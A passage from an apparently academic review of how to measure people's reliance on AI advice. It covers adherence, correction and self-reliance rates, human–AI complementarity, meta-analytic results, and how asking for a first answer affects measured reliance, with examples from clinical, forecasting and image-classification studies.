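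If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and people choose at random which recommendations to follow, their expected accuracy is 30 per cent plus 0.4 times their adherence. Increasing adherence from 50 to 90 per cent would raise accuracy from 50 to 66 per cent, even though people would still be choosing at random.

Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who start at 50 per cent adherence and 50 per cent accuracy with this AI, and then receive one of two kinds of explanation. With the first, adherence drops to 30 per cent, but people follow only correct advice. With the second, adherence rises to 90 per cent, but the few recommendations people still reject are all correct. Accuracy is 60 per cent in both cases, so a paper that reported only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good.

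They then applied the model to published experiments, including one by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) on static and interactive explanations and one by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) on predicting people's occupations. In the second experiment, the explanations highlighted either job-relevant words or words associated with gender. The last column of the table uses the formula above to estimate how accurate people would have been if they had followed the AI just as often but blindly.

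| Experiment and condition | Adherence | Accuracy | Accuracy if blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lai and Tan: static | 85.9% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Liu, Lai and Tan: interactive | 87.9% | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Occupations: no explanation | 59.6% | 59.5% | 51.4% |
| Occupations: job-related words | 61.0% | 56.9% | 51.6% |
| Occupations: gendered words | 56.5% | 58.0% | 50.9% |

Participants in the first experiment were slightly more accurate, but they did no better than someone who always followed the AI, which was right about 67 per cent of the time. Participants in the second did about five to eight percentage points better than someone who always followed the AI, so they could recognise some of the wrong advice. Neither type of explanation led to better results than no explanation.

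The revise-after-advice protocol allows a similar calculation for disagreements alone. In the 100-case example, someone who switched in a random 18 of the 35 disagreements would get about 67.7 cases right on average. The participant went from 60 right to 72. Switching that often at random would have produced about 7.7 of those 12 extra right answers, and the other 4.3 came from choosing when to switch better than chance.

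In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. According to the paper, the improvement should therefore not be taken as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

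Other studies have found similar patterns in RAIR and RSR. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations, Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw which features the AI had used, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. Both effect sizes are very uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with examples mainly making people more willing to switch.

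### An AI that sees too much dengue

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) shows how the kind of mistakes an AI makes can affect both scores. In the experiment, 46 people in the United Kingdom, most with little medical knowledge, used lists of symptoms to diagnose fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. They diagnosed each patient before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Each person judged 60 cases with each of two AI models, in random order.

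The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of patients with each disease. For the other, they removed most of the cold and influenza cases, leaving almost nine dengue patients for every patient with either of the other diseases. This is called class imbalance, and it makes a model predict the common category too often. On new patients, the balanced model was right 81.9 per cent of the time and the unbalanced one 73.2 per cent.

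Participants saw a much worse record than that, because the researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model. Both models therefore appeared to be right exactly half the time. This selection gave the researchers enough wrong advice to calculate RSR and ruled out a difference in overall accuracy as an explanation for the results.

| Model | Average RAIR | Average RSR |
|---|---|---|
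| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Unbalanced | 0.12 | 0.75 |

With the unbalanced model, participants kept more of their right answers but corrected far fewer of their wrong ones. Both differences were statistically significant, and the second, in RAIR, was much larger. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the model's bias and stopped following its advice, even when the advice was right.

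The unbalanced model seems even worse when the scores are considered together. Participants gave up 25 per cent of their right answers when the model was wrong, but corrected only 12 per cent of their wrong answers when it was right. With the balanced model, they gave up 42 per cent and corrected 55 per cent. The higher RSR with the unbalanced model therefore doesn't mean that participants were better at recognising bad advice.

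What participants knew may also partly explain the low RAIR. The researchers had told them that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but it was over-represented among the patients they saw with the unbalanced model. It was reasonable to reject a dengue diagnosis because the disease is rare, but doing so lowered a participant's RAIR if the patient did have dengue. Guo and colleagues describe this problem, and the experiment can't show how much of the difference it explains.

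The unbalanced model also affected the initial answers. Over the 60 cases, participants became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw the advice. RAIR and RSR treat the initial answer as the person's own judgement, but by the later cases that answer already reflected the AI's earlier advice.

### The case for scoring by outcome

Despite these problems, there is a strong case for using outcome-based scores to compare groups. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to see an AI with or without explanations, and both groups judge the same cases with the same recommendations. Some of the wrong advice will have seemed worth following, but this will be true for both groups. If one group has a higher RAIR and the same RSR, it made better use of the advice. The researcher can conclude this without knowing what an ideal decision-maker would have done, provided there are enough cases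 and participants that chance differences in the initial answers don't matter.

RAIR and RSR also need fewer assumptions. A researcher can calculate them from the two answers, the advice and the correct answer. To estimate the benchmark that Guo and colleagues propose, the researcher must also decide what information people could have used and which cases were similar enough to group together, so two careful researchers could reach different conclusions about the same participants.

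Scoring a revision by its outcome is fairer the more the correct answer depends on information the person could see. A law school admission question contains everything needed to solve it, so someone who accepts a wrong answer from the AI has missed something they could have found. That is less true of predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where even the best possible judgement will often be wrong.

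Sometimes people most need to know the outcome of a revision. A hospital considering an AI system needs to know how often doctors will switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, even if each switch was reasonable at the time. It needs results from typical patients, with the AI making errors at its usual rate, because an experiment that makes half the advice wrong may change how readily people follow it.

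The defence is weaker when the groups see different cases. In the dengue experiment, each model had its own set of 60 patients, so the difference in RAIR could reflect the patients as well as how people responded to the model. Showing each group a different model's diagnoses for the same patients would remove the difference in patients, though the two models would still be right and wrong about different ones.

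## When the person and the AI together do better than either

In the 100-case example from the previous section, the person gets 60 cases right alone, the AI gets 75, and the person with the AI's advice gets 72. The advice improves the person's answers, but if accuracy were all that mattered, it would be better to use the AI's answers directly.

Complementarity means the final answers are more accurate than both the person's own answers and the AI's. This is a stricter test than improvement over the person alone, and many experiments can't apply it because they never measure the AI's accuracy by itself.

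Improvement over the person alone is sometimes the more relevant test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that it is useful when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. An organisation may also want to know whether a new way of working beats its present one. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives the example of the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, in which an AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and also helped them find cancers. Compared with two radiologists working without AI, this cut the reading workload by 44.3 per cent, with a similar detection rate. The result is a good argument for the new arrangement, but it doesn't establish complementarity without a comparable result for the AI alone.

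Comparing people's performance with AI only to their unaided performance can also mislead when both change over time. In Heydari's example, performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of the AI grows from 10 points to 15, although people are doing worse both with and without it.

### The arithmetic of disagreements

Suppose a question has two options and nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Cases that both got right then stay right, and cases that both got wrong stay wrong. The result depends on what the person does with the disagreements:

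team accuracy = both-right share + RAIR × only-AI-right share + RSR × only-person-right share

In the example, the person has a RAIR (share of wrong answers corrected) of 0.6 and an RSR (share of right answers kept) of 0.7, so the result is 50 + 0.6 × 25 + 0.7 × 10 = 72.

The AI's own accuracy is the both-right share plus the only-AI-right share. Subtracting this from team accuracy shows that the team beats the AI when:

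RSR × only-person-right share > (1 − RAIR) × only-AI-right share

The left side counts how often the person rightly overrules the AI, and the right side how often they wrongly overrule it. In the example these are 7 and 10, so the team gets three fewer cases right than the AI alone. The team does better than the person alone when the advice corrects more of the person's answers than it spoils, and here it corrects 15 and spoils 3. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity, under the same assumption about agreements.

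If the person's RAIR rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the team would get 50 + 20 + 7 = 77 cases right, more than either the person or the AI alone. Improving RSR alone would not be enough, because even a perfect RSR of 1 would only match the AI's 75. According to *Explain To Decide*, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the pair of scores produces complementarity. By that definition, a RAIR of 0.8 with an RSR of 0.7 would be appropriate here, but a RAIR of 0.6 with an RSR of 1 would not.

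Someone who switches at random can't achieve complementarity on a two-option task, because their expected score lies between their unaided score and the AI's. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that deferring to an AI because of its better record may be appropriate but can't produce a team that beats the AI.

The equation doesn't cover every kind of task. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that people can average two numerical estimates, or settle on an option that neither they nor the AI first proposed. For example, a person might estimate a distance of 500 kilometres as 450, and the AI might estimate it as 560. Their average, 505, is closer to the truth than either estimate. Averaging can therefore produce complementarity even if the person doesn't know which estimate is closer.

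### Less room beside a more accurate AI

The team cannot beat the AI by more than the only-person-right share, because overruling the AI helps only in those cases. This share is 10 in the example, so the team could get at most 85. A more accurate AI leaves fewer such cases and more cases in which overruling it hurts. The table shows what happens if the person still gets 60 cases right, including 40 per cent of those the AI gets wrong, and has an RSR of 0.7.

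| AI right | Only AI right | Only person right | Highest possible team score | RAIR needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 10 | 85 | More than 0.72 |
| 85 | 31 | 6 | 91 | More than 0.86 |
| 95 | 37 | 2 | 97 | More than 0.96 |

With the most accurate AI, a person who rejects correct advice in only one disagreement in twenty makes the team worse than the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a similar limit for the concurrent protocol. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, a person who follows it in fewer than 40 per cent of cases cannot beat it, however well they choose which cases to follow. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is 80 per cent.

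How far the team can outperform both the person and the AI also depends on how much their errors overlap. If the person gets 60 of 100 questions right and the AI gets 75, they could share anywhere from 35 to 60 right answers. If they share 35, a perfect choice between their answers would get all 100 right. If they share 60, the AI is right whenever the person is, so the team could never beat it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between human and AI errors, and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real forecasting questions. Prompting the models to make different errors from people helped little.

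*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap on 3,957 questions on topics such as unsafe plans and deceptive answers by AI systems. Unaided people, voting in groups of three, were right on 62.5 per cent and the AI on 65.3 per cent. Only the people were right on 12.7 per cent and only the AI on 15.5 per cent, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78 per cent. Some of this possible gain came from the selection of tasks, because the researchers had excluded those on which a test model scored 70 per cent or more.

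One kind of assistance offered people three possible answers with reasons, while another divided the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 and 64.5 per cent. But on questions that the AI got wrong, people's accuracy was about 36 to 37 per cent without assistance and 21 to 22 per cent with it. The comparison was observational, so assistance may not have caused the whole drop. The researchers also tried automatic rules for choosing between a person's answer, unaided or assisted, and the AI's. They tested 260 set-ups, and the best rule in each did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than the better of the two sources.

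### Results across many experiments

The best-known evidence on complementarity is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on generative AI appeared. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to combine studies with different scoring systems.

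| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – on creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

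People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the teams did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Results differed by a statistically significant amount between decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, where they produced open-ended work such as text or images. However, there were only 34 results for creation tasks, too few to show that teams beat both the person and the AI on them.

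Whether working together helped depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. On bird photographs, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

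Another, simpler explanation is that a person who is already more accurate than the AI has no gap to close. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. If the person is the more accurate of the two, any net improvement produces complementarity. If the AI is more accurate, the person must first improve enough to match it. People gained more from the AI on the hotel reviews, where the team fell short, than on the birds (14 points against 9). Across the meta-analysis, improvement over the person alone was also larger where the AI was the stronger of the two.

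*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract their results. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (0.45 to 0.61). They again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

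The newer analysis therefore confirms the main finding, with some caveats. Only 171 of its results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these may differ from the rest. The researchers checked the AI agents on just 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this was a correlation across studies that also differed in other ways.

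Some teams do better than either the person or the AI alone, even though the average effect is below zero. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school admission experiment and agreed with its original conclusion that teams beat both the person and the AI in every condition, though an ideal decision-maker could have done considerably better. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the two baselines. The "human-only" participants already had recommendations from a conventional algorithm, so the experiment tested what the language model added to an existing tool.

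### What revision data add to three averages

A researcher can test for complementarity with only three averages, but they don't show why a team succeeded or failed. In the 100-case example, a person who corrected 12 of the 25 wrong answers and kept all 10 right ones would score 72, as would someone who corrected 22 and kept none. The first person is never misled but rejects a lot of good advice, while the second accepts every piece of bad advice. To tell them apart, the researcher has to record each person's answers to every case before and after the advice.

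Campagner and colleagues collected such records from seven revise-after-advice studies of clinicians' diagnoses. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers, and the last two are calculated from the published case counts.

| Study | Initial | AI | Final | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
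| Bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The final diagnoses beat both baselines in the last three studies, the only three in which clinicians were initially more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. Judging by the case counts, however, clinicians in those four studies seem to have followed the AI too little. They kept at least 85 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but corrected only 16 to 41 per cent of their wrong answers when it was right. In the knee study, they overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. If they had accepted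 its advice in 47 of those 238 cases, they would have beaten it. All four studies also used simulated AI systems, which may have affected how far clinicians followed the advice.

Averages over participants can hide differences too, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* observes. Suppose an AI scores 75. One participant goes from 60 to 72 with its help, and another stays at 84. Their average rises from 72 to 78, which is higher than the AI's score. Yet the first participant still scored below the AI, and the second didn't improve. With revision data, researchers can run the test separately for each person, provided each has judged enough cases.

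The assumption about agreements held on heart traces, where clinicians changed an answer the AI agreed with only once in 840 judgements. It held less well in the colitis study, where clinicians corrected 52 wrong answers although the AI had also been wrong, and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones although the AI had also been right. The net gain of 37 was more than half of their total improvement of 70 over their initial answers. They may have improved because they looked at the case a second time, but a comparison of initial and final answers would credit that improvement to the AI.

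## How asking for a first answer changes the result

Researchers who use the revise-after-advice protocol assume that the initial answer is what the person would have decided without AI, and that every later change is due to the AI. The colitis study gives reason to doubt this, because clinicians in it corrected many answers that the AI had also got wrong.

Small departures from the assumption can cause large errors in the estimate of how much the AI helped. In the 100-case example, the person went from 60 right answers to 72, so the AI seems to have added 12. If, without an AI to fall back on, they would have taken more care and got 65 right, the AI added only 7. If they took full care but would have gained 3 right answers just by reading each case again, the AI added 9.

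People may put less effort into a first answer because they expect help. They may improve just by looking at the problem twice, or change an answer because the screen prompts them to. All three effects make the AI look more influential than it is. But people may also stick to an answer because they have already stated it, which makes the AI look less influential than it would be if they saw its advice from the start.

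### Comparing first answers with a no-AI group

The most direct test is to have a randomly chosen group answer the same cases without AI advice and without expecting any. If their answers are about as accurate as the initial answers of the group that later gets advice, and tend in the same direction, then the assumption that initial answers match what people would decide without AI holds on average.

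In the experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers recruited about 150 people for each of three groups: one discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, one discussed it with another participant, and one decided alone. People with an advisor stated a non-binding preference before the conversation and made their decision after it. Those who decided alone did so without first stating a preference. Neither kind of advice changed how people divided the money.

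Comparing the final decisions with those of the no-advice group measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the request for a preference. Comparing the stated preferences with the no-advice group's decisions would test whether a first answer matches an unaided decision, but only the decisions involved real money. Someone might say they would give away half and then keep everything, without any influence from the advisor. For a fair comparison, the first answer would also need to have consequences.

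### Less effort when help is coming

When participants are paid only for their final answer, those who rely on the AI most may take the least care with their first answer, because they lose nothing by guessing. When they guess, they disagree with the AI more often and then switch to its answer, which raises both the switch rate and the apparent benefit of the AI.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a similar problem in the concurrent protocol, where a person can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own. A person who cares only about reward and effort will accept the AI's answer when:

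AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one earns nothing, and working out a case feels like losing 0.6p. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 75 per cent of the time will accept answers from an AI that they know is worse, and that is right only 65 per cent of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the work.

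In the experiment that followed, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for classifying a photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

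| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every case | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but some people only appeared to work independently. With a bonus on every case, the rate at which people chose to solve a case and then submitted the AI's answer rose from 17.3 to 45.4 per cent. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they had solved cases themselves just to collect the bonus.

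The revise-after-advice protocol makes this kind of copying impossible because people give their initial answer before they see the AI's, so researchers can safely reward accurate initial answers. For example, they can pick one of the two answers at random after each trial and pay for that one. If 10p is at stake and the chances are even, each answer is worth up to 5p on average, so a careless first answer costs the participant money. Liu and Sinchaisri's scoring of initial forecasts worked in a similar way. One drawback is that payment can make people more careful than they would be in their ordinary work.

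### Does expecting advice change the answers?

Five preregistered experiments, with 2,019 participants in total, varied whether people expected to receive advice. Participants estimated quantities such as the carbon footprint of a product or the number of objects in a picture, then saw an estimate attributed to an earlier participant. In two experiments, half the participants knew from the start that they would get advice and a chance to revise, while the rest found out only after giving all their initial estimates. In the other three, the researchers told people that advice was either 80 or 20 per cent likely.

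The last column of the table shows how much higher the weight of advice was when people expected advice, or thought it likely, than when they didn't.

| Experiment | People | When advice came | Difference in weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | After all initial estimates | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) |
| 2 | 292 | After all initial estimates | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| 3 | 119 | After each estimate | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
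| 4 | 297 | After each estimate | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) |
| 5 | 1,111 | After all initial estimates | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

People followed advice slightly more when they expected it, but only when it came straight after each estimate, as it does in most revise-after-advice experiments. The researchers suggest that after a long run of other questions, people regard each earlier one as closed, even if they expect to return to it. If this effect is general, published weights of advice slightly overstate how much people follow advice they don't expect.

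Expecting advice did not consistently change people's initial estimates. In the second experiment, people who expected no advice gave more extreme and more varied estimates, but the other experiments did not confirm this. None of the five experiments showed a clear effect of expecting advice on how much people improved between their initial and final estimates.

This is fairly good evidence against a large loss of effort, at least when the advisor is another layperson and accurate estimates earn a reward, as they did in all five experiments. People have less reason to try hard when they expect help from an AI they believe is much better than they are. The experiments also can't separate the effect of expecting advice from the effect of expecting a chance to revise, because participants always expected both or neither.

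### A second look and a box to fill in

Researchers can measure how much people change their minds without advice by showing some cases again with no recommendation. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment that did this. Participants made eight decisions, each time giving an initial choice and a confidence rating. They then saw either the AI's advice or the message "No advice available". After that, the same scenario appeared again with their initial choice filled in, and they could confirm or change it.

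The researchers wanted to know how an AI that sometimes gives no advice affects people's willingness to accept its later advice, but the trials without advice can also serve as a control. Suppose people change 6 per cent of their answers on a two-option task when they get no advice. If they ignore the advice they do get and change their answers just as often, they will still appear to follow the AI in 6 per cent of disagreements. A switch rate of 51 per cent, as in the 100-case example, would be well above this, but a rate of 8 per cent would be weak evidence that the advice had any effect.

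If people read the message "No advice available" as a sign that the case is too hard for the AI, they may doubt their own answer more. A neutral request to check the answer would avoid this.

Asking the same question twice may also put pressure on participants to change their answer, because they may conclude that the researcher expects a different one. No-advice trials include both this pressure and any benefit from a second look, so subtracting their results from those of the advice trials removes both. To separate the two, a researcher could replace the compulsory second answer with an optional "change my answer" button for some participants. Filling in the initial choice on the revision screen, as in the abstention experiment, makes it easier to leave the answer alone, but may also encourage people to keep an answer they would not have given again on a blank screen.

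### Veterinary X-rays

A stated answer can also be hard to give up. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise. The AI, a set of image classifiers, flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 per cent.

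| | AI shown at once | AI shown after provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

"Clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. The figures in the top row are high mainly because most findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11 per cent of them, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have matched it 89 per cent of the time. The row for flagged findings is more informative. The difference in that row came almost entirely from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Radiologists marked 76 per cent of these when they saw the AI's output at once and 65 per cent when they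 saw it later. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent.

The group that diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. Of these changes, 65 were towards the AI, about 5 per cent of the answers that had initially disagreed with it. Random wavering can't explain many of those 65, since the group changed only five of the more than 9,000 answers with which the AI agreed.

These revisions raised the group's agreement with the AI by about 0.6 percentage points. But agreement was about 2.6 points higher in the group that saw the AI immediately than in the other group's provisional diagnoses. If those provisional diagnoses were similar to unaided ones, the AI raised agreement roughly four times as much when radiologists saw it immediately. The ratio is very rough because the groups were small and the published percentages are rounded. Still, a prediction based only on the revisions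 could have badly underestimated the AI's influence on radiologists who see it immediately.

The radiologists who diagnosed first may have made few revisions because they felt committed to their initial answers. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Another possible explanation is effort, because revising meant returning to a finished case. The experiment provides no way to distinguish between these explanations. However, asking for a provisional diagnosis did not slow the radiologists down. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray.

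### Order effects in other tasks

Seeing advice before forming an opinion can lead people to follow it less closely. *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) reports five studies in which some participants formed an independent judgement, saw advice and then revised, while others saw the advice first. Those who saw it first adjusted away from it and gave fewer estimates close to it than the other group.

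The form of the answer may explain the contrast with the radiologists. People who see an estimate of 60 before making their own may use it as a starting point and look for reasons to go a little higher or lower. People who have already said 40 can adopt 60 if they find it more convincing. A radiologist deciding whether a finding is present can't make small adjustments like these. Whatever the reason, researchers can't correct for the effect of a first answer by adding a fixed amount to the measured reliance, because a first answer sometimes raises reliance and sometimes lowers it.

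The two protocols also differ in the order in which people see the evidence and the advice, which can matter by itself. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary either before or after a set of user reviews, then rated their attitude and their intention to buy. The AI summary had more influence when it came first, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Some of the apparent commitment to an initial answer may therefore come from seeing the evidence before the advice.

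Radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once agreed more closely with it, which Fogliato and colleagues call anchoring, a term that suggests a bias. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) objects to the use of this term for another experiment. In that experiment, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that an AI was 85 per cent accurate and showed them practice cases that matched this figure, then gave them advice that was right only 58 per cent of the time. Collins argues that people who trusted the advice were using the information they had been given, so their mistakes don't show a bias. He adds that the experiment could detect independent thought only when people disagreed with the AI. The data therefore don't show whether people adjusted from the AI's answer or accepted it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

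His objection applies to the X-rays too. The AI was right on 94 per cent of findings, more often than either group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw its answers straight away followed more of its mistakes, but they would have been more accurate overall if they had followed its answers more often.

### First answers as a way to reduce over-reliance

If people follow an AI less after committing to an answer, software designers could reduce reliance on it by asking for an answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think before they accept a recommendation. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise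 the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that changed when people saw the AI's suggestion. In the first, people made an initial decision before seeing it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and with no AI. The table gives the results for choosing the right ingredient to remove.

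| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, though people with no AI still did much better in the cases where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was right in three quarters of cases, this implies that people with the forcing designs did somewhat worse when it was right. Forcing people to think seems to have made them follow the AI less in general, and only a little better at telling good suggestions from bad. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

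These figures combine all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs. Answering first and waiting 30 seconds both give people time with the problem before they see the AI, but only answering first asks them to commit to an answer. The lack of a detectable difference between these two fits the idea that time to think matters more than commitment, but it isn't strong evidence, because each participant used only two of the nine designs in the wider experiment.

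Other results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which making a prediction first slightly improved accuracy, and an earlier experiment of their own that found no detectable difference. Asking for a first answer is a reasonable precaution when an AI is often wrong in ways that people can notice. With a more accurate AI, it may lead people to reject more good advice than bad.

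### Estimating reliance without a first answer

Researchers can avoid these effects by using the concurrent protocol, but then they can't see which answers the AI changed. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues estimate this statistically in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (2022). They asked 60 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog", "oven" or "bicycle". Participants alternated between blocks of 48 photographs with the AI's advice on screen and blocks of 16 without it.

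The unaided blocks show how good each person is at the task and how hard each photograph is. From these, the model estimates the chance that a particular person would have got a particular photograph right alone. It assumes that people never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with. When the AI is right, the person can give the correct answer either because they would have reached it anyway or because they switched:

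chance of a right answer with correct advice = unaided chance + (1 − unaided chance) × reliance

Suppose people get a photograph right 60 per cent of the time alone and 84 per cent of the time with correct advice. The advice could help only in the 40 per cent of cases they would otherwise get wrong, and it raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, so reliance is 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.6. The full model uses a similar equation for wrong advice, and lets reliance vary with the person's confidence and the AI's confidence and accuracy.

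To check the estimates, Tejeda and colleagues gave the same task to 75 other people using the revise-after-advice protocol. In both groups, people followed the AI more when they were unsure, when it was confident and when it was more accurate overall, though the numbers differed somewhat. Final accuracy was also similar. With the weakest, middle and strongest AI, people were right 57, 62 and 68 per cent of the time in the concurrent protocol and 56, 61 and 65 per cent in the revise-after-advice protocol.

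Asking for a first answer seems to have changed little on this task. The conditions were favourable, because people are good at recognising everyday objects and participants saw the correct answer after every trial, which helped them learn when to trust the AI. The veterinary radiologists had a harder task and got no such feedback.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) uses a different model to describe how people predict whether someone has diabetes. It first estimates how much weight people give to each piece of information about a patient when they decide alone, and then how the AI's advice shifts those weights. If participants gave an initial answer, the model rules out sets of weights that would have led to a different one. This makes the estimate more precise only if the initial answer really is independent, so the model relies on the protocol's main assumption.

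Both methods produce probabilities, so they can't recover what a person would have answered on a particular occasion. They also need unaided decisions from similar people on similar cases. If participants rest during the unaided blocks until the AI is available again, the estimates will be wrong in much the same way as careless first answers.

### Which uses of AI the protocol represents

Medical researchers test diagnostic software in reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a set of scans with and without the software. Researchers can collect both readings in one sitting by having the clinician record a diagnosis before seeing the software's output. This revise-after-advice protocol closely matches practice in hospitals that use the software as a second reader, after the clinician has reached a provisional diagnosis.

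Asking for a first answer is a poor match for a hospital that displays the software's marks as soon as the scan opens. There, researchers can instead have each clinician read the same scans in two sessions some weeks apart, once without the software and once with its output visible from the start. Half the clinicians should begin with the software and half without it, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Researchers can still compare each clinician's diagnoses with and without the software, but clinicians don't have to commit to a diagnosis just before seeing the AI's. This design requires a second full session, and clinicians may remember some of the scans.

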